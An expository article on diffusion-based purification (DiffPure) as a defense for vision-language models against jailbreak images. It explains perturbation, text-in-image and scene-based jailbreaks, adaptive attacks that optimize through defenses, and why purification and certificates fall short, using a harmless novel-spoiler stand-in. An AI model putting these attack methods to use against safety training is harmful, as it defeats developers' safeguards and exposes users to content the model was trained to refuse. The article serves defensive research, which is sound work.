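# Diffusion-based purification of images and its limits as a defense against jailbreak images

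## Jailbreak images and the idea of cleaning the input

Diffusion-based purification is a defense for AI systems that take pictures as input. Before a picture reaches the system, a separate program adds random noise to it and then removes the noise, which is meant to remove any hidden tampering too. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, to protect image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Researchers have since used it to protect chatbots that accept images. A jailbreak image can make a chatbot comply with requests that its developers trained it to refuse, and a method designed to keep a classifier accurate may not prevent this.

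### How a picture enters a language model

A multimodal model, which most papers call a vision-language model (VLM), takes images as well as text and answers in text. The language model inside it works on vectors, which are lists of numbers. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each one, and computes the probability of every possible next token from the sequence so far. Images must also be converted into vectors before the language model can process them.

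Vo (2026), in the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*, describes how these models usually process a picture. A vision encoder cuts the picture into square patches, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch's pixel values into a vector. Further layers mix information between the patches, so that the vector for a patch of fur also reflects the ear next to it. The language model computes its answer from these visual tokens and the text tokens together. In Qwen3-VL, a family of open models, a small connecting network merges each two-by-two block of visual features into a single token of the width the language model expects, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). A picture of 896 by 896 pixels has 3,136 patches and so becomes 784 visual tokens, the figure given in *VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark for reading long texts from images. *A failure of Imagination* (2026)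 explains that in Qwen2.5-VL, the preceding generation, the resulting vectors enter the language model's input in the same way as word vectors. A change in the pixels can therefore shift the probability of every word in the answer.

Refusals come from a later stage of training. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) describes the two main methods at the time. In instruction tuning, developers show the model example instructions with the answers they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to imitate people's preferences between answers, and training pushes the language model toward answers that the second model scores highly. Both methods make the model very likely to refuse a harmful request, but they don't install a rule that the program checks before it answers.

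Much of this training used only text. Two early multimodal models, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, attach a vision encoder to Vicuna, a finished text model, without changing its weights, so their refusals come from Vicuna. Qi and colleagues warn that text-based RLHF does not automatically protect multimodal models. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the paper on VLGuard, a dataset for safety training with images, also reported weaker safety for visual inputs.

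### Perturbations and their budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixel values computed to alter a model's behavior. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls the altered input an adversarial example, which it defines as an input that is similar to the original by some measure of distance but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose.

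Such changes can be very small because they are anything but random. A model's gradient gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a slight change would raise or lower some quantity of interest. An attacker who can compute it shifts all the values a little in the useful direction and repeats. For a classifier, the survey by Fu and Zhang (2026), *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, states the problem in a form that amounts to

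$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(C(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

where x is the picture, δ the perturbation, C(x+δ) the classifier's output, y the correct label and L a measure of error. The condition under "max" is the perturbation budget. The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the ceiling on it.

Digital pictures usually store each pixel as three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. A budget of 16/255 lets each number move up or down by at most 16, about 6% of the range, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 104 to 136. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, treat 8/255 as imperceptible and 64/255, a quarter of the range, as perceptible. Fu and Zhang report that a budget of only 1/255 was enough to reduce CLIP's accuracy on photographs of pets from 87.4% to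 1.0%. CLIP is a model that matches pictures to captions, and it supplies the vision encoder in many multimodal models.

To build a jailbreak image, an attacker optimizes the image to raise the probability of text that safety training had made improbable, rather than to produce a wrong label. Qi and colleagues did this in 2023 with a perturbation budget of 16/255, with larger budgets, and with no limit on the perturbation. A small budget matters less here than it did for classifiers, because if the person uploading the image is also the one who wants the forbidden answer, they don't need to hide the perturbation from anyone.

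The same attack is harder on text, mainly because words can't be changed by small amounts. NIST points out that images form a continuous domain, to which gradient methods apply directly. Stored pixel values are whole numbers, but 256 levels are fine enough for the approximation to work. A picture also has far more numbers to adjust. In MiniGPT-4, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 32 tokens. Qi and colleagues calculated that there are about 10^362,507 such pictures, against 10^128 texts of 32 words from a vocabulary of ten thousand. Limiting each change to 16/255 still leaves far more pictures than texts, since each of some 150,000 numbers can take up to 33 values.

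Their experiment was consistent with the count. Searching for adversarial text of the same length took roughly twelve times the computation and still did worse on the attacker's objective than a picture perturbed by at most 16/255. The text did weaken the model's safety, however, and Qi and colleagues caution that no theorem guarantees that pictures are easier to attack with, and that better methods of searching through words could narrow the gap.

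### Three kinds of jailbreak image

A jailbreak image makes a safety-trained model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Perturbation is only one way to make such an image, and researchers disagree on how to classify the rest. *DefenSee* (2025), a paper on defenses, divides the attacks into perturbation-based and structure-based ones. Chen and colleagues separate images of text, images that supply a meaningful context, crowded composites meant to distract, and images found by optimization. Three kinds are enough for discussing purification, which depends on where in the picture the attack is.

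A harmless stand-in shows the difference. Suppose that developers had trained a model never to give away the ending of a detective novel.

- **A perturbed picture.** The user uploads a photograph of a teapot and asks who the murderer is. With the original photograph the model refuses. With a copy whose pixel values differ by at most 16 steps, it names the murderer. The teapot has no bearing on the question.
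- **A picture containing written instructions.** The upload is a white page on which the user has typed "Name the murderer in this novel". The accompanying text only requests that the model do what is on the page.
- **A picture whose visible subject supports the request.** The upload is a drawing of a book club with the last chapter open on the table, and the user asks the model to continue the members' conversation. The scene makes the forbidden answer look like a natural part of the task.

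Real attacks follow the same patterns with harmful content. FigStep turns an instruction the model would refuse into an image of text, and VisCo builds a scenario around a picture. Some attacks, such as HADES, combine methods. *DefenSee* describes HADES as moving the harmful words from the prompt into an image of text and adding a generated picture on the same harmful theme.

A purifier that works perfectly restores the original image of the teapot. It also leaves the page legible and the book club recognizable, because it is meant to preserve an image's words and subject.

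How dangerous each kind is depends on the model and the year. *StructBreak* (2026) reports that images of text have lost much of their effect on frontier models such as GPT-5, which recognize text more reliably and have specific defenses. It also reports that perturbations often transfer poorly between models and become less effective when the image goes through ordinary processing such as compression. Purifiers try to exploit this sensitivity to processing. *StructBreak* presents a competing attack based on complicated diagrams, so its authors had some reason to stress the weaknesses of older attacks.

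### What the attacker knows

The result of a test depends heavily on what the attacker knows. NIST distinguishes three levels. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most send inputs and observe outputs. A gray-box attacker falls in between, though the exact meaning varies between papers. In work on purifiers, the term usually means, as it does for Lin and colleagues, that the attacker knows the model and its task but not the defense in front of it.

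This grey-box attacker is realistic because many products run on models whose weights anyone can download. An outsider can compute gradients on a private copy, perturb a picture and upload it to the product without knowing how the product will process it. The attacker can also be someone other than the user. Lin and colleagues study software agents that shop on web pages, where a seller could perturb a product photo to steer the purchase. An attacker without the right weights can still compute a perturbation on one model and try it on another. Qi and colleagues found that their images transferred to some extent among three open models.

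In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defense and optimizes the image against the whole system, including the cleaner. NIST counts this as white-box knowledge and explains that testing under assumptions that favor the attacker shows how a system holds up in the worst case. Adaptation can make a large difference even against a very simple defense. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, PRAC, which measured the attack success rate on Qwen3-VL, the share of attempts that gave the attacker the desired result. Ordinary JPEG compression cut the rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, but it rose back to 53.3% when the attackers optimized their images through the compression step. A defense tested only against attackers who ignored it can therefore score worse in later tests, as purification defenses often have.

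### How a diffusion model learns to remove noise

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) defines a diffusion model as a generative model that learns to reverse a process of adding noise. To train one, a program takes a picture from a large collection and mixes in Gaussian noise, a separate random number from a bell curve for each pixel value. A neural network receives the noisy picture and the noise level, then estimates the noise. Because the program has a record of the noise it added, it can correct the network after each attempt. It repeats this over the whole collection and at all noise levels, from faint grain to pure noise.

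In Nie and colleagues' mathematical version, the network estimates the "score", which is the direction in which a small change to the noisy picture would make it more probable at that noise level. Up to a scaling factor, this is the same as estimating the noise, because removing noise moves the picture in that direction. To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and follows the estimates in many small steps, each leaving slightly less noise.

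The network cannot recover the exact original, because many different pictures could produce the same noisy image. It fills in the missing detail with what is typical of its training images. Purification may therefore remove a computed perturbation, which photographs don't normally contain, but it may also remove unusual details that are genuine. A purifier such as DiffPure adds only some noise to the incoming picture, so that enough of the picture remains to guide the reconstruction.

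### Changing the model, rejecting the input or changing the input

One way to protect a model from perturbed pictures is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacked pictures and train the model to handle them correctly. This became the standard defense for image classifiers, but it reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures. In Fu and Zhang's comparison, the method TeCoA, which retrains CLIP's vision encoder in this way, raised robust accuracy (the share of pictures classified correctly under attack) on pet photographs from 1.0% to 38.4%. Accuracy on ordinary pet photographs fell from 87.4% to 62.1%. The attack in that comparison had a perturbation budget of only 1/255.

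Qi and colleagues thought the approach was unlikely to work against jailbreaks, partly because it would be too expensive for models of this size. Most such methods also assume a fixed list of classes, whereas a chatbot can answer with any text, and they assume small perturbations, whereas an attacker who doesn't need to hide the changes can make larger ones. Training only the vision encoder is less ambitious, but *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), a paper on perturbations that transfer between models, notes that this still takes large amounts of data and computation and that the gains often don't fully carry over to the multimodal model.

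Detection leaves the model unchanged and rejects suspicious inputs. It needs a reliable sign of tampering, and simple ones can fail. Chen and colleagues measured the variety of pixel values and the compressed file size in composite jailbreak images, and neither reliably distinguished the attack's tiles from harmless photographs. Those tiles carried no computed perturbation, so the result does not rule out detectors for perturbed images. Even a detector that works leaves an honest user without an answer if somebody else has tampered with their picture.

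A purifier is any preprocessing step that tries to remove a perturbation from a picture before the main model receives it. In the broadest sense, this includes JPEG compression, blurring and rounding the colors to fewer levels, which Lin and colleagues group together as transformations that take little computation. More elaborate purifiers rebuild the image with a generative model, which has learned what real pictures look like.

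Generative purifiers existed before DiffPure. In 2018, Defense-GAN used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained against a second network that separates real pictures from generated ones. PixelDefend, also in 2018, used an autoregressive model, which builds a picture pixel by pixel. From 2019, several groups used energy-based models, which rate how plausible a picture is and adjust it step by step to improve the rating. Nie and colleagues judged that such purifiers usually performed worse than adversarial training, particularly against adaptive attacks. They cited the common explanations that GANs reproduce only part of the variety in their data, energy-based models generate poor pictures, and the methods lack the right kind of randomness.

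Diffusion models produced better and more varied pictures, and randomness is built into them, but they appealed to operators of multimodal models as much for their convenience. A purifier is trained without using the attack or the model it protects, so an operator can add one to a finished system without retraining anything or knowing how the next perturbation will be made. The operator does not need the model's weights either, since the purifier handles only the picture. For this reason, Qi and colleagues tried DiffPure on their jailbreak images, calling it "plug-and-play", and ran it with Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator. Three years later, Lin and colleagues still describe a plug-in purifier as the natural first line of defense for agents that read web pages.

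A purifier protects a system only if the operator keeps it switched on, and Qi and colleagues point out that anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave it out. The operator does not have to know the attack, but someone still has to decide how much noise to add, because too little leaves the perturbation in place and too much destroys the picture as well.

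## How DiffPure works and what its theorems guarantee

DiffPure's main setting is the diffusion time t*, which determines how much noise is added before denoising. Nie and colleagues used other groups' published diffusion models unchanged, one for each test dataset. They also proved two theorems about the procedure, but neither shows that it removes the perturbation at the noise levels used in practice.

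### Adding the noise

These diffusion models work with pixel values rescaled from 0–255 to the range from −1 to 1. In that form, a color picture of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 196,608 numbers. If x_a is the attacked picture, DiffPure computes the noisy version in a single step:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;z$$

Here z contains one independent random number for each pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. α lies between 0 and 1 and falls as t* rises. The first factor lowers the picture's contrast, and the second sets the strength of the noise. Their squares add up to 1, which keeps the spread of the values roughly constant.

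α follows from a noise schedule β(t), the rate at which noise enters at time t:

$$\alpha(t) = \exp\Big(-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds\Big), \qquad \beta(t) = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,t$$

*Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), which introduced this formulation, sets the two constants to 0.1 and 20. *SDEdit* (2021), an image-editing method with a very similar procedure, lists the same values for the families of models that DiffPure uses. With these values, the general integral given in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) comes to 0.1t + 9.95t². At t* = 0.15 the integral is 0.239, so α is 0.79. The picture keeps 89% of its contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.46. At t* = 1, less than 1% of the contrast remains.

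For comparison with a perturbation budget, it helps to scale the noisy picture back up to full contrast. The noise then has standard deviation

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

which is 0.52 at t* = 0.15. Since the range from −1 to 1 covers 255 steps, this is about 66 steps in ordinary pixel values.

### Removing the noise

The way back follows a stochastic differential equation, an equation for a quantity that changes partly by rule and partly at random:

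$$dx = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,\big[x + 2\,s_\theta(x,t)\big]\,dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\;d\bar w$$

Time runs backward from t* to 0, so dt is negative. The term s_θ(x,t) is the neural network's estimate of the score, the direction toward more probable pictures, and θ stands for the network's trained weights. The last term is a small random disturbance. No formula gives the solution, so the program approximates it in short steps. For a step of length h, the update is

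$$x \;\leftarrow\; x + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)h\,x + \beta(t)h\,s_\theta(x,t) + \sqrt{\beta(t)h}\;z$$

with a fresh z each time. Each step restores a little contrast, moves the picture along the score and adds a small amount of new noise. Nie and colleagues used steps of 0.001, which makes 150 of them at t* = 0.15. When they tried steps ten times finer, robust accuracy barely changed.

Using fewer, larger steps also does little harm to robust accuracy. *Purify++* (Zhang, Luo and Zhang, 2023) compared step counts on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. With the simplest solver, robust accuracy was 89.3% with 100 steps and 88.0% with 25, but the same reduction made images generated from scratch much worse. The researchers suspect that purification tolerates larger steps because it starts from a slightly noisy image rather than pure noise.

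The noise added in the forward process has to be random. Zhang and colleagues point out that a deterministic equation can produce the same distribution of images at every noise level. Running that equation forward and then backward returns the input exactly, with the perturbation still in it.

At t = 0 the program has a purified image, x̂(0). It converts this image back to ordinary pixel values and passes it to the main model in place of the upload. The main model then runs as usual, and the user's text goes to it directly, without passing through the purifier. Because each run uses new random numbers, the same upload comes out slightly different each time.

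*DensePure* (2022) gives a useful description of what comes out: a random draw from the clean pictures that could have led to the noisy one. If the network's score were exact, the probability of a candidate picture u would follow from Bayes' rule:

$$P(u) \;\propto\; p(u)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|u - x'\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

In this formula, x′ is the noisy picture scaled back to full contrast, and p(u) measures how probable u is among the kind of pictures the model was trained on. The double bars with the 2 denote the L2 distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values. A candidate u scores well if it looks like a natural picture and is close to x′. Closeness to x′ favors the attacker, because x′ is the attacked picture plus noise, so only p(u) can count against the perturbation. More noise makes σ larger, which reduces the input's influence on the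 result.

### What the noise does to the two distributions

The first theorem compares clean pictures with attacked ones as whole populations. Let p_t be the distribution of clean pictures after noising up to time t, and q_t the distribution of attacked pictures after the same treatment. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

$$D_{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t) = \int p_t(x)\,\log\frac{p_t(x)}{q_t(x)}\,dx$$

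This is the average evidence, per noisy clean picture, that the picture came from the clean population. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Its unit is the nat, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Nie and colleagues prove that the divergence changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,D_{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\int p_t(x)\,\big\|\nabla\log p_t(x)-\nabla\log q_t(x)\big\|_2^2\,dx \;\le\; 0$$

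The integral is the average squared gap between the scores of the two populations. It can't be negative, so the divergence falls until the populations coincide. *LoRID* (2024) proves the same result for discrete noising steps more briefly, by showing that the divergence at one step equals the divergence at the next plus a term that is never negative.

The proof assumes little about the attacked images beyond smooth densities that fall off quickly, so it would also hold for photographs of cats and photographs of dogs. Noise gradually removes every difference between two populations of images, including the differences the main model needs. Nie and colleagues expect noise to remove the perturbation first because it consists of small local structures. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the theorem does not establish it.

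The theorem also gives no rate at which the divergence falls. Nie and colleagues infer that some t* brings it below any chosen threshold. This is plausible near t* = 1, where the clean and adversarial populations are both almost pure noise, but a purifier run from there would return natural-looking pictures of something else. Matching the clean population is a much weaker property than recovering the picture the user uploaded.

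The step from noisy pictures to purified ones needs a further assumption. *LoRID* notes that earlier theoretical work assumes a perfectly learned score. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) object in *DiffBreak* that the score network is itself a neural network that an attacker can manipulate.

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested whether purification protects by making attacked images, as a group, more similar to clean ones. They measured similarity with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images using features that a neural network extracts. Purification reduced the distance between attacked and clean images, but across purification methods and noise levels, a smaller distance did not reliably go with higher robust accuracy.

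### A 16/255 perturbation under the noise

The forward formula determines how much of a perturbation survives at a usable t*. If an attacker moves every value in a 256-by-256-pixel image up or down by the full 16 steps, each change is 0.125 on the scale from −1 to 1. At t* = 0.15, the formula shrinks that change to 0.111 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.46. The noise is about four times as large as the change, so nobody could reliably tell from a single value whether the attacker had raised or lowered it.

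The attacker changed 196,608 values, though, and the noise is independent across them. An observer who had the original picture and the perturbation could subtract the original from the noisy picture, flip the sign wherever the perturbation is negative, and average the results. The perturbation would then add up while the noise largely canceled. Averaging multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by the square root of the number of values, here 443, which raises it from 0.24 to 107. The average would therefore lie 107 standard deviations from where it would be without an attack.

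In nats, the count uses the divergence between two bell curves of equal width, which *CLIPure* (2025) gives as the squared distance between their centers divided by twice the variance. For a perturbation δ under DiffPure's noise this becomes

$$D_{KL} = \frac{\alpha\,\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\,(1-\alpha)}$$

which is about 5,700 nats in the example. The following table gives the same calculation at other settings.

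| t* | Contrast kept, √α | Noise, √(1−α) | Noise at full contrast, in steps of 255 | Divergence for the 16/255 perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 22 | 51,000 nats |
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 43 | 13,400 nats |
| 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 66 | 5,700 nats |
| 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 435 | 130 nats |

These figures are upper bounds, because real perturbations don't push every value to the limit. The perturbations Yuezhang and Wei computed on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 had an L2 size of about 1.08, compared with a maximum of 1.74. At that ratio, the 5,700 nats would fall to about 2,200. A purifier also has neither the original nor the pattern to compare with, so the divergence between the two populations is lower than that between one known pair of images.

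Still, the count shows why "the noise drowns the perturbation" is a poor argument. Zhang and colleagues count two noisy values as merged when the gap between their centers is no more than the sum of three standard deviations of each. By that standard, a 16/255 change merges at a t* of about 0.003, or three steps out of a thousand. The t* values that Nie and colleagues found useful are at least 25 times higher.

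The purifier may not rebuild the perturbation even if a trace of it survives. Suppose the output could only be the clean picture or the attacked one. At t* = 0.15, the closeness factor in Bayes' rule is larger for the attacked picture by a factor of e to the power 5,700. For the clean picture to be the more likely output, its probability under p must be higher by an even larger factor. This is plausible because the factor comes to about 3% per value when spread over 196,608 values, and a pixel-level pattern that hardly ever occurs in photographs could easily lower the probability by that much. A perturbation that resembled natural texture would lower it less. The outcome depends on what the network has learned about such patterns, which theorems about the noise can't determine.

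### A bound that allows for damage

The second theorem concerns a single picture. Nie and colleagues assume that the network's score never exceeds a fixed size, C_s/2. They then show that, with probability at least 1 − δ (here a small chance of failure, not the perturbation), the purified picture x̂(0) and the clean picture x satisfy

$$\|\hat x(0) - x\|_2 \;\le\; \|\epsilon_a\|_2 + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1}\;C_\delta + \gamma(t^*)\,C_s$$

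The first term, ‖ε_a‖, is the L2 size of the perturbation. The function γ(t*) is half the integral of β up to t*, so it grows with the amount of noise. The constant C_δ depends on the number of pixel values and on the chosen δ:

$$C_\delta = \sqrt{2d + 4\sqrt{d\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}} + 4\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}}$$

where d is the number of pixel values.

The bound includes the full size of the perturbation, and its other two terms only add to that. It is therefore smallest at t* = 0, where the purifier does nothing and returns the attacked picture. The bound supports Nie and colleagues' argument that t* should stay small, but it can't show that purification removes any of the perturbation.

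The reason lies in the proof, where Nie and colleagues split the reverse equation into a part that only rescales the picture and adds noise, and a part that contains the score. Without the score, the procedure returns the clean picture plus the whole perturbation plus noise. Only the score could remove the perturbation, but the proof replaces the score with its largest possible size and adds that to the error, ignoring its direction.

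The bound is also very loose numerically. In the 16/255 example at t* = 0.15, with 95% probability, the perturbation term is 56 and the noise term is 327. Even if the score term were zero, the bound would allow the purified image to differ from the clean one by a root-mean-square of 110 pixel levels out of 255. Most photographs differ from a uniform middle gray by less than that, so a plain gray image would usually satisfy the bound too.

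Actual purified pictures are much better than this, though they are no closer to the clean originals than the attacked pictures were. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Yuezhang and Wei found that purification raised the average L2 distance to the clean picture from 1.08 to 3.64. The largest change to any single value rose from 8 steps to about 80. In the DiffPure paper, Nie and colleagues wrote that purified pictures "match the clean images", which describes how they look to a person. Purification replaces the attacker's small, computed change with a larger one that the attacker did not choose, which a classifier may handle much better.

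### Choosing the diffusion time

*NADD* (2026) still treats the choice of t* as the main constraint on diffusion purifiers, because stronger attacks require more noise, but a large t* removes the image's overall meaning and causes the main model to misclassify it.

Nie and colleagues measured both effects on CIFAR-10. As t* rose, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell steadily, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. The best t* was between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the type of attack. In one comparison, increasing t* from 0.075 to 0.1 raised robust accuracy from 77.4% to 81.4% and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 91.0% to 89.0%. Stronger attacks developed later reduced robust accuracy scores like these considerably, but the loss on ordinary pictures doesn't depend on the attack.

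For face photographs with a 16/255 perturbation, the same team raised t* to 0.4 and 0.5. At 0.5, the picture keeps only 28% of its contrast, and the noise is more than three times as strong as the remaining image. Each classifier answered one yes-or-no question. The eyeglasses classifier was right on 93.9% of unattacked faces at t* = 0.4 and 93.8% at 0.5, and the smile classifier on 89.8% and 87.6%. Glasses survive heavy noise better than the shape of a mouth, so the highest usable t* depends on how much detail the main model needs. A chatbot user may ask about anything from glasses to the small print on a receipt.

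Larger perturbations make t* harder to choose. σ has to be four times as large to swamp a 64/255 perturbation as thoroughly, value by value, as t* = 0.15 swamps a 16/255 one. That takes a t* of about 0.40, which leaves the image with 43% of its contrast. The operator has to fix t* without knowing how large the perturbation will be.

Researchers have tried to widen the usable range of noise levels. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the noise schedule, because DiffPure's forward process lowers contrast as well as adding noise, which makes different pictures indistinguishable sooner than necessary. They tested a process that leaves contrast unchanged, using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Nearly every noise level gave similar robustness, and all of these did better than the usual process at its best setting. However, digits are simple pictures and remain legible under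 noise that would ruin a photograph. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) sets the amount of noise separately for each picture instead of using a single fixed t*.

### Certificates from a majority vote

Noise can give a real guarantee, but only in a different arrangement. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analyzed a system that makes many noisy copies of a picture, classifies each one and returns the most frequent class. If the winning class appears with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, then no perturbation with an L2 size below

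$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\,\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With two classes the formula reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5, a class that wins 90% of the time has a radius of 0.64, and one that wins 99% of the time has a radius of 1.16.

The proof finds the worst classifier that would still produce the observed frequencies. This classifier is a detector that adds up evidence along the direction of the perturbation, like the observer in the 16/255 example who has the original and the pattern. Even then, a perturbation of size ‖δ‖ shifts the evidence by only ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations, so the winning class keeps its majority if its lead is larger than that. Cohen and colleagues also show that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the classifier. A real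 neural network may well withstand perturbations outside the radius, since it is not the worst case, but this is not guaranteed.

An ordinary classifier does badly on very noisy pictures, which would leave p_A low and the radius small or zero, so Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy pictures. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, instead put a diffusion model in front of a ready-made classifier. They chose the diffusion time at which (1−α)/α equals the σ² they wanted, added the noise, removed it in one pass and classified the result. The classifier was more accurate with one pass than with many small steps. They argue that each further step adds new noise and can only destroy information about the original. The base classifiers in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still follow this design.

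Unlike the theorems about DiffPure, this guarantee needs no assumption about the diffusion model. A badly trained denoiser lowers p_A and so shrinks the radius, but the certificate is still valid. However, the certificate applies only to the vote. DiffPure in its usual form has no certificate because it purifies an image once and passes on the result.

The vote is slow because nobody can compute p_A exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, accepting a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. This took 110 seconds for one picture from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The number of copies also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if every copy gets the same label, certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 copies. Predicting without a certificate is much faster, but with only 100 copies the system gave no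 answer for 12% of pictures.

On ImageNet, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Carlini and colleagues certified the correct class for 71.1% of pictures at an L2 radius of 0.5, 54.3% at 1.0 and 13.1% at 3.0. According to Cohen and colleagues, a perturbation of size 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 steps, a hundred pixels by 25 or a thousand by 8. A perturbation that changes every value in a 224 by 224 picture by 16 steps (16/255) has an L2 size of 24, about 49 times the radius of 0.5 and eight times the radius of 3.0. A perturbation within 0.5 could change only 63 of the picture's 150,528 values by 16 steps, or all of them by a third of a step.

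More noise would not close the gap. In the 256-pixel example, the perturbation shifts the evidence by 107 standard deviations, while a certificate from 100,000 copies covers about four. Covering the perturbation would take noise about 27 times as strong, with a standard deviation about seven times the range from black to white. Higher resolution doesn't help either. Cohen and colleagues note that larger images stay recognizable under stronger noise, which allows larger radii, but the L2 size of a 16/255 perturbation grows just as fast. Kassis and colleagues object to certificates on practical grounds, because the radii are small and each input requires thousands of samples.

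### From class labels to written answers

A majority vote needs a small set of possible answers, which a chatbot doesn't have. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, point out that if every distinct answer counts as a class, the number of classes is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the maximum answer length. Two noisy copies of an image can produce the same refusal in different words, and then neither wording wins a majority. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) also applies the smoothing argument to multimodal models, but its analysis treats the protected system as a classifier and assumes that multiplying all pixel values by a constant doesn't change the prediction.

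Seferis and colleagues solve the problem by adding a judge. The multimodal model answers the same prompt for many noisy copies of the picture, and a second language model labels each answer harmful or harmless. The two labels are classes, so the radius formula applies to them. The judge can be wrong. If it errs at a rate ε and labels a share q of the answers harmless, the true share is

$$p = \frac{q-\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}$$

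If q is 0.90 and ε is 0.05, p is 0.94. They also prove that if q is above one half, p is at least q for any ε below one half.

Both results assume that the judge makes the two kinds of error equally often, which real judges may not do. Suppose a judge labels every harmless answer correctly but mislabels 40% of harmful answers as harmless. If only 30% of the answers are harmless, the judge will label 58% of all answers harmless, and the system will wrongly certify that the majority are harmless.

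They tested the method on LLaVA 1.6, an open multimodal model, using harmful prompts from Qi and colleagues' jailbreak experiments. They added noise with σ = 0.5 and used no denoiser. Of the four prompts whose results they plot, one could not be certified because the model gave mostly harmful answers to the noisy copies. The average certified radius over all prompts was similar to those of image classifiers. Using a hundred noisy copies gave about half the radius that ten thousand gave. On four data-center graphics processors, a hundred copies took 2.8 seconds and a thousand took 38 seconds.

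With σ = 0.5 and ten thousand copies, the formula can't give a radius above about 1.6. A 16/255 perturbation of a 224-pixel picture can be fifteen times as large, so the certificate does not cover an attack that uses most of that budget. The certificate also holds only for one picture with one fixed prompt, so a change in the user's wording requires a new certificate. Most importantly, it certifies the majority label, not a text that the system could show to the user. If 60% of the answers are harmless, the label is "harmless", but a randomly picked answer would be harmful 40% of the time.

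## Tests on image classifiers and how stronger attacks changed the scores

The theorems don't establish whether purification removes a perturbation, so researchers had to measure it, starting with image classifiers. In 2022 DiffPure scored higher than the best adversarially trained classifiers. Over the next three years, four groups attacked it with better methods. Its score on CIFAR-10 fell from 71% to between 3% and 48%, depending on the attack and on what the groups counted as a failure.

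### The scores of 2022

Nie and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker who optimizes each image against the purifier and the classifier together. Such attacks are slow, so they used 512 randomly chosen test images from each dataset. They ran AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that had become the standard way to compare defenses, and averaged each gradient over 20 runs of the purifier with different noise.

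On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 70.6%, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and a ResNet-50 classifier, DiffPure had 40.9%, compared with 37.9% for adversarial training. DiffPure was also slightly more accurate on ordinary images in both comparisons. Its three-point lead on ImageNet is small given that testing on 512 images has a sampling error of about two points.

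DiffPure's lead over adversarially trained models was much larger for attacks that those models had not been trained on. One of these, StAdv, bends the picture slightly instead of changing each pixel value separately. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained against ordinary 8/255 perturbations got 49.0% of images right under those perturbations but only 4.8% under StAdv. A normally trained classifier with DiffPure in front of it got 70.0% and 55.0%, respectively.

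### Why a random purifier is hard to test

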